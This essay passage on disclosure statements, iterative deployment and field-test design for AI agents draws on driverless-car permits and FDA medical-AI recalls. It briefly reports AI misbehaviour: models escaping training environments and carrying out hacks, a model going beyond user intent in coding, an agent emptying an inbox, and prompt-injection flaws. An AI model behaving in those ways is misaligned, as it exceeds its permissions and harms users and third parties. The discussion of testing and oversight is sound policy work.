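Disclosure can also work without many readers if it changes what companies do. In 2019, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined 60 studies of food labels. Labelling reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6%, while manufacturers reduced the artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3% and the salt by 8.9%. Public campaigns against trans fat may have contributed to its larger reduction. The comparison with agents is also imperfect, because a laboratory can measure the fat in a biscuit by a standard method,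 whereas a developer can improve an agent's published failure rate by choosing easier tasks.

### Outside checking and pressure to test more

Outsiders can make that kind of selection harder if developers publish enough information. In *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch reports reading the system card and adding an analysis of it to a reference website about a week after the product's release. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. Such readers can notice a missing test or an overconfident conclusion and explain it to people who would never read a system card. They can't tell whether the numbers are right, because they have no access to the tests.

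An OpenAI programme gives some outsiders that access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of the company's safeguards, monitoring systems and model alignment. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, publication and the responsible disclosure of problems. This could make the published results much more trustworthy, but how much will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, and whether they look at finished agent products or only at the models inside them.

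Publication can also push developers to test more, because leaving "What we haven't tested" blank looks implausible and listing many gaps looks bad. At the moment, though, a developer can be better off publishing nothing. ChatGPT agent has a published score of 67% on one of its prompt-injection tests. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluations for Perplexity's Comet, although security researchers had found several prompt-injection flaws in it during 2025. A shopper comparing published scores could easily conclude that ChatGPT agent was the riskier of the two.

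A standard form would reduce this unfairness. If every agent's page had a line for resistance to prompt injection, a developer with no results would have to write "not tested" or "not published" on it. Developers would still need to agree on what counts as an attack, since a score of 90% on an easy set of attacks may be worse than 67% on a hard one. An outside organisation could write the tests and keep some of them secret, so nobody could train an agent to pass those.

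### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Some details would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI left specific prompt-injection attacks out of the ChatGPT agent card to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". Customers have little reason to want the exact wording of an attack that still works, but they do need to know how often attacks succeed, and OpenAI published those rates without the wording. For most technical flaws, the developer can likewise publish the rate at once and the method after repairing the flaw.

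It is harder to decide whether to publish a list of untested uses, because it could show an attacker where to look. If Pigeon's makers disclose that they have never tested it with payment apps, a thief might start there. But withholding this would offer little protection, since an attacker can open an account and try. It would be safer to stop Pigeon from connecting to payment apps until someone has tested that use. Developers should probably not allow any untested use they consider too dangerous to disclose.

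### Whether disclosure shifts the blame

A more serious worry is that a developer could use a warning to avoid responsibility. Meta's terms already hold Muse's users responsible for what the agent does, and a detailed statement might strengthen that position. If a message went to the wrong person, Pigeon's makers could point out that they had published the risk and the customer had approved the message.

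This would be fairer for some failures than for others. A customer can check the address on a message, so a warning about wrong addresses gives them a real chance to prevent the harm. But they can do nothing about a flaw in the virtual machines on the company's servers, even if they are told about it. Some failures fall in between. A customer could read every message that Pigeon drafts, but an agent that requires this saves them hardly any time.

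The developer knows far more about the product than its customers and can usually reduce the risk more cheaply, so a published failure rate should not by itself decide who pays for the damage. The law may also limit the effect of a company's terms, and a customer who reads a disclosure has not thereby agreed to take part in a trial. But if developers expect every admission to count against them in court, they will write vaguer ones. A rule that gave them some credit for precise disclosure, but still required them to repair known faults, might encourage precision without letting them use disclosure to escape liability.

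### People who never chose the agent

Disclosure to users helps third parties least. Someone who receives a confidential message from Pigeon by mistake has never seen Pigeon's disclosure statement, and neither has the person whose secrets are in the message. In the Marketplace sale that Muse arranged, the buyer had no obvious reason to suspect that the seller didn't know about the visit.

Third parties often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only seven had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them.

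ChatGPT agent went further than the others by digitally signing its requests to websites. A site can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT agent, then admit, restrict or refuse it. The signature doesn't help someone who receives an email or a message from the agent. A line such as "Pigeon drafted this message for Ana, who approved it" would be more useful to them, and a way to reach Ana directly would be better still.

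A label showing that an agent wrote a message might lead a buyer to confirm an address before travelling, but even a perfect label wouldn't help someone whose medical details had already gone to a stranger. Third parties depend mainly on the agent's permissions and safeguards for protection. They have no say in either, which is a good reason to count harm to them separately in tests. Pigeon's 12 misaddressed messages may have been minor embarrassments for the senders but much worse for the people the messages were about.

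### What users, businesses and regulators need

A single document can't serve everyone well. Most users need a few facts when they connect an account or approve an action: what the agent can reach, what it most often gets wrong, what they can check and how to stop it. These facts should link to the one-minute statement, which should link to the full card.

OpenAI already publishes some of its information in layers. The GPT-5.6 card opens with the five most important things to know, including a warning that, in coding tasks, the new models showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a safety overview that refers readers to the full card. The overview describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison helps readers who already know how safe Sol was, but a new customer needs the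 actual rate.

**Business customers** can ask for more, and they need it because an agent may act for thousands of their own customers. OpenAI (2026) described Presence, a product for running agents in companies, as "proven" and "battle-tested". A buyer should ask which tasks it has handled, for how many companies, how often it failed and whether any of them resembled the buyer's company. The buyer could also run the agent in shadow mode on its own records and ask for notice before the developer changes the model.

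The safety documents that businesses usually receive don't cover these questions. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms define safety mainly as compliance and data security. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but these standards concern how a company manages and protects information, so an agent can meet both and still refund the wrong customer. Many platforms also leave safeguards to the business that builds the agent. That business has to test its own version, because the platform's developer has never seen its particular mix of instructions and permissions.

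Published results for the underlying model are only a starting point for assessing an agent. OpenAI, for example, ran its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant on the base model, without the wider system's safeguards. A company that builds an agent on such a model needs to know which safeguards come with it and which it has to add.

**Regulators** need the material that would be unsafe or too long to publish, including attack methods, failed tests, original records and the reasons for dropping a test. They also need to see how the evidence supports the decision to release. In some industries, companies explain this in a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about risk to its evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats full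 safety cases as a long-term aim because it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines concern training, but the same structure would suit an agent product. Pigeon's makers might claim that it won't delete email without approval. If they relied on the field test alone, they could show only that the rate of unapproved deletions was at most one in 8,000. They could make a much stronger case by removing Pigeon's permission to delete anything. A regulator could check that directly, without waiting for another 24,000 tasks.

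## Is releasing a product to the public an acceptable way to test it?

Some failures appear only when people use a product, so a developer that waited to find every failure first could never release anything. But that doesn't entitle a developer to release an agent in order to find out what is wrong with it. Both sides of this argument accept that laboratory tests are incomplete, but they disagree about how much a developer must find out before release, how many people it may expose to the agent at once, and whether those people should have any say.

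### The case for iterative deployment

Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for this approach: the company learns about threats from real use, society has time to adapt, and people get the benefits. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work) to arrive in one sudden leap. It therefore saw caution with weaker systems as practice for that moment, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with experience of each one helping to make the next one safe.

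The argument for testing by public release is weaker when the next system is very different from the current one. Years of experience with chatbots did not show how closely people would supervise an agent that could spend their money. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls OpenAI's document very good given its assumptions but strongly disagrees with several of them.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from an internal trial, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), in which staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. They saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sessions and then restored limited access. It also found that models which did better on the new tests behaved more safely in use. The trial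 is good evidence that real work reveals failures that tests miss. But the users were a limited group of employees, and the company could stop the model when it misbehaved, so the trial supports limited, monitored use much more strongly than it supports selling a product to the public.

A small early trial can reveal a flaw while exposing few people to it. Suppose a flaw affects one user in 1,000 each week. A trial with 5,000 users would produce about five cases in the first week, which is probably enough for the developer to notice the problem and look for its cause. A launch to 10 million users would produce about 10,000 cases that week, and the developer would learn little from the other 9,995. If the purpose is to learn, the developer should expose only as many people as it needs to. What more it could learn from a mass release is mainly about failures too rare to appear in a smaller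 one.

Delaying a release also deprives people of benefits, though this loss is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who missed out. If an agent saved 10 million people ten minutes a day, a six-month delay would deprive them of about 300 million hours. A developer can avoid some of this loss by releasing a limited version that drafts messages and compares prices but cannot send or pay. In a related point about slowing AI development as a whole, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that companies use "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If he is right, people could gain a lot from existing systems while developers test new ones.

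OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It suggests limiting such models to trusted users or constrained settings, or releasing only tools that the model has developed. Its position is less clear on who has to prove what before an ordinary release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that OpenAI's statement subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Requiring such evidence to block a release would allow almost any new agent product, because developers will seldom have it. The product's most serious failures may be too rare to appear in tests.

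### Whether competition makes agents safe

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have good reason to build safe agents. On 15 September 2026, a week after launching Muse, he wrote that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He added that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns without first calling on its competitors to do the same. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that the delay lasted several months and that he also argued companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument on the same day, saying that a company should pause if it notices that a product isn't safe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

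Competition does help when customers can see a failure and leave. An agent that keeps booking the wrong flights will soon lose its users. But customers could not have seen the flaws in Muse's virtual machines. Huang's rule has the same weakness, because a company can pause only for the problems it notices.

Customers also have little reason to stop using an agent that harms somebody else. Suppose an agent wins its user a lower price by inventing a rival offer. The user may be delighted, and the seller can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription because they don't have one.

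Muse's launch gives some support to both sides. Meta delayed it by several months, which shows that a company can hold back an important product without a law or an agreement with its competitors. Yet Meta's engineers were still repairing the product's isolation in the last two weeks before launch. Courts would weaken the incentive that Zuckerberg describes if they enforced the terms that hold users responsible for what Muse does.

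### Release as a social experiment

Engineers and philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone sold an AI agent. In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation, because nobody can fully predict what a new technology will do once people use it. They proposed that people exposed to the technology should give informed consent, as patients do in medical research.

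van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, develops this idea. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was. By this definition, a wholly new agent product is experimental however many benchmarks it has passed.

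Waiting for better predictions doesn't fully solve the problem. In 1980, David Collingridge described what scholars now call the control dilemma. While a technology is new, its makers can easily change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be hard to change because so many people depend on it. For an agent, this early period can be very short. People downloaded Muse more than 10 million times in about ten weeks. Van de Poel's answer is to introduce a technology gradually, monitor its effects and correct it along the way. Up to this point, he and OpenAI largely agree.

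They differ in how much they ask of the experimenter. Van de Poel sets out 16 conditions, which he derives from codes of medical ethics. They are not a checklist, because a strong enough moral reason can override any of them. Eight of them apply to agents fairly directly:

| Condition | An agent release that would meet it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | The developer first runs every laboratory test that could find the same failure | Someone has to think of the test |
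| Monitoring that respects privacy | The developer counts failures without reading everyone's mail | Many failures are visible only in the mail |
| Ability to adapt or stop | The developer can switch off a permission for all users | People may have come to rely on it |
| Containment of harm | The agent has spending limits and can't delete anything | Tight limits make it less useful |
| Deliberate scaling up | Access widens only after staff have checked the results so far | Competitors may not wait |
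| Right to withdraw | Users can disconnect their accounts at any time | Their correspondents can't |
| Protection of vulnerable people | Children and people who can't check its work get extra safeguards | The developer may not know who they are |
| Repair or compensation | The developer reverses the damage or pays for it | Nobody can take back a disclosed secret |

The condition that there be no other way to learn the same thing rules out many public tests. Laboratory tests could probably have found most of the Muse failures described earlier, so Meta did not need a public release to discover those. It had a better reason to test the Marketplace sale in public, because that sale depended on what a real seller understood.

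A public release is an experiment rather than a gamble only if the company monitors its effects and can stop it. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* argues that people learn little from a new technology unless they watch its effects closely, and that an experimenter should in principle be able to end an experiment that goes badly. A company that releases an agent and waits for complaints isn't monitoring it adequately, even if it calls the release a preview. OpenClaw, the program that emptied a researcher's inbox, doesn't meet the second condition because it runs on its users' own computers, where its makers can't simply switch off every copy.

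### Whose consent counts

An agent's users accept its terms, but that is a weak form of consent. Most people don't read the terms, and the information they would need may not exist. Van de Poel raises this second objection to informed consent for new technologies in general. Doctors in medical research usually know the possible effects of a treatment, even if they aren't sure how likely each one is, but some possible effects of an experimental technology are unknown.

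Third parties have not agreed to anything. When Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's Signal message, it had read the sister's words without anyone asking the sister. But requiring consent from everyone an agent might affect would be impractical. Suppose a user has 500 contacts, and each has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that all 500 agree is less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so at least one person would usually refuse and block the agent. Van de Poel objects to such individual vetoes because they would hold however large the benefit to everyone else.

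Martin and Schinzinger tried to avoid the problem by letting a group give consent on behalf of people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk. Van de Poel replies that if everyone in the group must agree, any member can again veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. He would instead have a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment. To stop the majority from sacrificing a few people, he adds that those involved should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to leave it, and that the risks and benefits should be distributed fairly.

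A subscriber at home can disconnect an agent, but an employee whose company gives one access to the shared mailbox may have no way to opt out short of finding another job. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work.

Some ethicists think people worry too much about experiments and too little about untested products. An article published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) describes an "A/B illusion", in which people object when a company compares two versions of something without their consent but accept it when the company imposes one untested version on everyone. If a developer doesn't know whether its agent should ask before giving out a home address, trying both versions and counting the complaints could be more ethical than guessing. This is a good reason to measure the effects of a release, but not sufficient reason to release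 the agent, since the developer could also stop it from giving out addresses at all until more is known.

### The call to recall open-ended agents

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wants the current generation of AI agents taken off the market for now. In an August 2026 PBS interview (Brangham, 2026), he asked for binding best practices and for criminal liability when companies ignore them and cause harm. By October he had gone further, arguing in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) that these agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that the US government should impose a temporary recall, as it might for a car with defective brakes. He was responding to a series of incidents at OpenAI and a newly reported one at Anthropic.

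The comparison with brakes is only partly convincing. A car recall usually concerns an identified defect, and the manufacturer can tell when the defect is repaired. Marcus would keep agents off the market until companies can fix them, but he doesn't say which test an agent would have to pass. Without such a test, a temporary recall could last for years. On the other hand, a driver whose brakes sometimes fail should stop driving before anyone has found the cause, and Marcus argues that companies should likewise withdraw agents now.

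Recalling agents from customers would also not have prevented some of the incidents that led to the debate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that two hacks by OpenAI models in the summer of 2026 involved models that had escaped from training environments. The phrase "open-ended agents with internet access" covers both agents that compare train times and agents that can empty a bank account. Withdrawing particular permissions, such as making payments without approval, would remove much of the danger to customers with less disruption than a recall.

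Marcus repeated his demand on 24 November, this time asking companies to withdraw such agents voluntarily and the government to intervene if they refuse. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he also regrets that there are still no independent scientific panels to review AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. He objects to chief executives with large financial interests deciding what to release. That objection holds even if withdrawing the agents is a bad idea. In California, a public agency makes this kind of decision for driverless cars. The FDA's record with medical AI shows that the value of such a review depends heavily on what the reviewer asks for.

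### California's permits for driverless cars

California allows driverless cars onto its roads in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a human safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, or public use. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Companies that are testing must report collisions to the DMV within ten days. Rules the DMV proposed in 2025 set a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. Since July 2026, state law has let police issue a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

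The state can also withdraw permission, as the DMV did in October 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. About three weeks earlier, one of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Pedestrians never individually agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but a public agency decided on their behalf and can reverse its decision. This is close to the collective approval that van de Poel recommends, whereas a personal agent can reach millions of inboxes without any comparable permit.

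Waymo's record is the best evidence that a gradual release can work. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is close to the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although the 82% figure is for injury crashes, not deaths. Nobody could have collected this evidence in a laboratory, and Waymo built up to it over years of driving, much of it with safety drivers.

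Even such a long record doesn't cover every situation. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. California could restrict where the cars drove without recalling the whole fleet. A regulator with similar powers over agents could suspend their payments on unfamiliar websites and still let them sort email.

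### The cost of waiting for perfection

The driverless-car debate also produced the best-known calculation of the deaths that delay can cause. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared different rules for when to allow driverless cars. The most permissive rule allowed them once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the stricter ones waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the scenarios for how quickly the cars would spread and improve, the permissive rule saved more lives in the short term. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

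As a simplified example, suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and driverless cars that are 10% safer could take over a tenth of the driving. They would prevent about 400 deaths a year, so a five-year delay would lead to about 2,000 preventable deaths. If early use also helped engineers improve the cars, the number would be higher.

Whether early release saves lives, however, depends on how safe the cars are at the start. If the same cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 400 extra deaths a year. Even under the permissive rule, a regulator must have reason to believe, before a car is released, that it is already safer than the drivers it replaces. Developers who argue that delaying the release of agents does harm would need equivalent evidence, and for most of the work that agents do, nobody has it.

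### Recalls of medical AI

Drug testing is stricter than either approach to cars. A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before approval. Phase 1 tests its safety and dosage, often in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work in a larger group of patients, perhaps a few hundred. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Trial participants give informed consent, and more people receive the drug only as evidence about it accumulates. After approval, the developer watches for rarer side effects.

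Most AI medical devices in the United States reach patients by an easier route, 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market and doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. Their search may have missed some trials. But gaps in the evidence can accumulate under 510(k), because manufacturers can base their claims on older devices that weren't thoroughly tested either. The same could happen with agents if developers treat each new product as a small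 extension of the last.

Missing trials matter only if the untested devices are worse, and two studies have looked for signs of this in recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Of those recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

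Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, clearance period and medical specialty. The association with the type of manufacturer was even stronger. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch quickly. Their devices might also be more widely used, so more people could notice a fault.

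This was an observational study, so it can't show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies that skip validation may also take less care over manufacturing. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, had little time to follow devices cleared after 2022 and did not count software updates unless the manufacturer labelled them as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, though it did not identify an error. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of harm, because a device that hasn't been recalled may have a worse fault that nobody has found.

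*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern, but weaker evidence that the lack of a clinical study was the cause. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. Much of this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences. They estimated that a typical device would have a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlapped almost completely.

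Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information about clinical studies is associated with a higher risk of recall. They estimate a 39% higher recall rate, but the 95% interval runs from a 16% lower rate to one 3.5 times as high. They count a result as evidence of higher risk if the probability that the risk is higher is at least 80%, which is a fairly loose standard. Recall was much more strongly associated with hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

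Together, the studies make it plausible that testing on patients prevents some failures, but they don't show how many. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike those it was designed for. Agents commonly fail in this way too.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

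**Updates.** A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trial, but an agent's developer may change the model, the instructions or the tools every few weeks. If a developer updated its agent once a month, the results of a two-year trial would describe a product 24 versions out of date. Fast updates also allow quick repairs, but these repairs make failures harder to count. Lee and colleagues' method would find hardly any recalls of agents, because a developer can normally repair a fault with an update and never call it a recall.

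A driverless car has one task, and most medical AI devices have a narrow one. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted, and a doctor can check whether a program has correctly spotted a bleed on a brain scan. A personal agent's tasks are open-ended. It may book a holiday and dispute a gas bill on the same day. A single permit for all its tasks would either require an impossible amount of testing or mean very little. Separate permits for sending messages, making payments and deleting files would be more practical, because each would have a limited set of harms to test for.

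**Reversible errors.** Unlike a fatal crash, a misfiled email can be corrected in seconds. If the 10 million people who save ten minutes a day with an agent each spent two minutes a week correcting it, they would lose less than 3% of the time they had saved. It seems acceptable for a developer to learn about such errors from the public, provided that users can see them and know how to reverse them. But a developer should not use the public to find out how often its agent sends medical records to strangers, because nobody can reverse that error and the person it harms may never have heard of the product. Other errors can be reversed only sometimes or too late to prevent harm. For example, a bank may refuse to refund a mistaken payment, or may refund it only after the user's rent is due.

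**Measuring harm.** Researchers can count injuries per million miles in crashes involving self-driving cars and compare them with the record of human drivers. Medical researchers can measure deaths and readmissions, though most trials of AI devices don't. Developers of agents have not agreed on what to count, or whether to count it per task, per user or per hour. They also lack a human baseline, because hardly anyone has recorded how often human assistants send a message to the wrong person. Kalra and Groves had such a baseline for driving, so they could ask what happens when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. To ask the same about an email agent, researchers could give people and the agent the same few thousand messages to send and compare their mistakes. They would still have to decide how to weigh minor mistakes, such as a wrong calendar entry, against serious ones, such as a leaked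 medical letter.

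## What should a field test before general release involve?

A field test exposes real people to an unproven agent, so the developer should decide beforehand what to learn from it and how to limit the damage. There is no standard design to copy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) finds no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough, even in the laboratory, so each project makes its own rules. But medicine and software engineering already have most of the methods a developer would need. Suppose again that we have Pigeon, the invented email agent, and its makers now want version 4 to send routine replies without asking the user first.

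### A question and an operating envelope

A field test should ask a specific question, such as whether Pigeon, when it sends routine replies without approval, sends fewer to the wrong person than its users do. "Is Pigeon safe?" is too vague to test. The makers should also decide which answer would make them keep the approval step. If no result could change their plans, the test would expose people to the agent for no reason.

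They then need to write down the operating envelope. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines one in five parts: the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply and the agent's level of autonomy. The paper distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only suggests actions. At the second, it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At the third, it acts within set limits and asks when it is unsure. At the highest, it works alone and reports afterwards. Each level should require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark than the one below.

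Under this scheme, Pigeon would jump from the lowest level to the third. Its field test might cover only replies in English to people the user has written to before, with no attachments and nothing about money or health. The software should enforce these limits, because a volunteer could otherwise exceed them without knowing it, for example by connecting a payment app.

Even a well-defined envelope is hard to cover with tests. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios derived from a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, while those based on invented customer types covered 33.1%.

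### Volunteers unlike the staff

Employees are the easiest volunteers to find. In Project Deal, an experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in San Francisco, who each received $100. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 transactions in a week, worth just over $4,000. A small experiment can help answer one of Anthropic's questions, whether stronger models would have an advantage in negotiations. But according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the company described the participants as "a self-selected participant pool". People who work at an AI company probably give clearer instructions than most customers, and colleagues have little reason to cheat one another.

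Pigeon's makers should set quotas for testers who differ from their staff, such as pensioners, people who share a mailbox and people who have never deleted an email. They could also pay some people who had no plans to use an agent to take part. They should look at each group's results separately, but small groups are likely to reveal only common problems. If none of 50 pensioners has a particular problem, it could still affect up to about 6% of pensioners.

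Some people, such as a doctor whose mailbox is full of patients' letters, would suffer unusually badly from a failure, so it makes sense to leave them out of the first test. But the makers then have no evidence about how the agent handles such mailboxes, and should exclude these people from the general release until they have run a further test with stronger protection.

### Shadow mode first

In the first week, Pigeon would run in shadow mode. It would draft a reply to each routine message and record whether it would have sent the draft, while the user replied without seeing it. The makers could then compare the drafts with the user's replies.

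Even a short period in shadow mode can be worthwhile. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank to check new customers against rules on money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulated test then traced the problem to a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A laboratory team that worked only with English names might never have noticed this problem. As long as the bank's usual checks continue, a miss in shadow mode does not let anyone through.

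The makers need to record what Pigeon does while producing each draft. Huo and colleagues point out that many failures are visible only in this record. If Pigeon opened a folder of medical letters to answer a question about lunch, the reply might still look perfect. The record is sensitive, so volunteers should know who can read it and how long the company will keep it.

### Approval and a way to undo harm

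Next, Pigeon would send messages that its users approve. Utah used a similar step in a trial of AI prescription renewals that it announced in January 2026. Doctronic's system handles about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier ones, such as those for pain and ADHD. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the system can renew drugs in that class on its own.

Treating each drug class separately is sensible, because success with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. But 250 reviews without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%. If the system then handled 50,000 renewals in that class, as many as 600 could be wrong. Doctors could reduce this uncertainty by continuing to check a random sample. The reviews also measure only whether a doctor agrees with a renewal, not how the patient fares on the drug.

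Approval protects people only if they read what they approve. The makers could measure this, with the volunteers' agreement, by occasionally showing them a draft with a planted mistake, which the system would not send even if they approved it. If volunteers approved 60 out of 100 such drafts, nobody should count their approval as a strong safeguard. The makers should also count Pigeon's own mistakes that volunteers catch, or they will overestimate how well Pigeon would do alone.

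Once Pigeon begins sending messages on its own, a 15-minute delay would give users time to stop one. Deleted messages could go to a folder that Pigeon can't empty. The software could also group all the actions in a task so the user can undo them together. For example, if Pigeon wrongly moved a meeting, one click could restore four people's calendars, although anyone who had already read the new time would need a correction. Payments are harder to reverse, so they should always need approval during the test, and the company should set aside funds to compensate people. The company should also try the undo button on a deliberately damaged test account before any volunteer needs it.

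### A comparison group

Pigeon's makers could get the human baseline that email agents lack by randomly assigning some volunteers to continue without the agent. If people misaddressed one message in 1,000 and Pigeon one in 2,000, 100,000 messages in each group would produce about 100 errors without Pigeon and 50 with it. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The makers would have to look for errors the same way in both groups, because closer checking in one group would make its error rate appear higher.

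Project Vend shows the limits of a field test without such a comparison. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, with real customers and a limited amount of real money, and the first phase went badly.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper software for managing customer relationships and an AI "chief executive" as its boss. It also added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the company kept changing the system throughout and didn't clearly separate the phases, so it's hard to tell which changes helped. It could have tested the effect of the AI chief executive by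 giving it to only some of the machines. Even after these improvements, Anthropic saw a wide gap between "capable" and "completely robust".

It is also useful to compare results from the laboratory and the field. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), announced in 2024, combines model testing, red-teaming and field testing, in which ordinary people use an application under normal conditions. Taking the same application through all three can show what each one misses. The tasks in ARIA's pilot were fairly harmless, such as discussing a television series without giving away the plot, so agent developers can copy the pilot's method, but it provides little evidence about agents that handle money.

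### Measures and stopping rules

The makers should define a serious failure before the test starts. For Pigeon, it might be any disclosure of private information to the wrong person, or any irreversible loss to the user of more than $100. If staff write the definition afterwards, with a launch date approaching, they may be tempted to call an awkward case minor. The makers could give the test plan to an outside organisation so that nobody can quietly change it.

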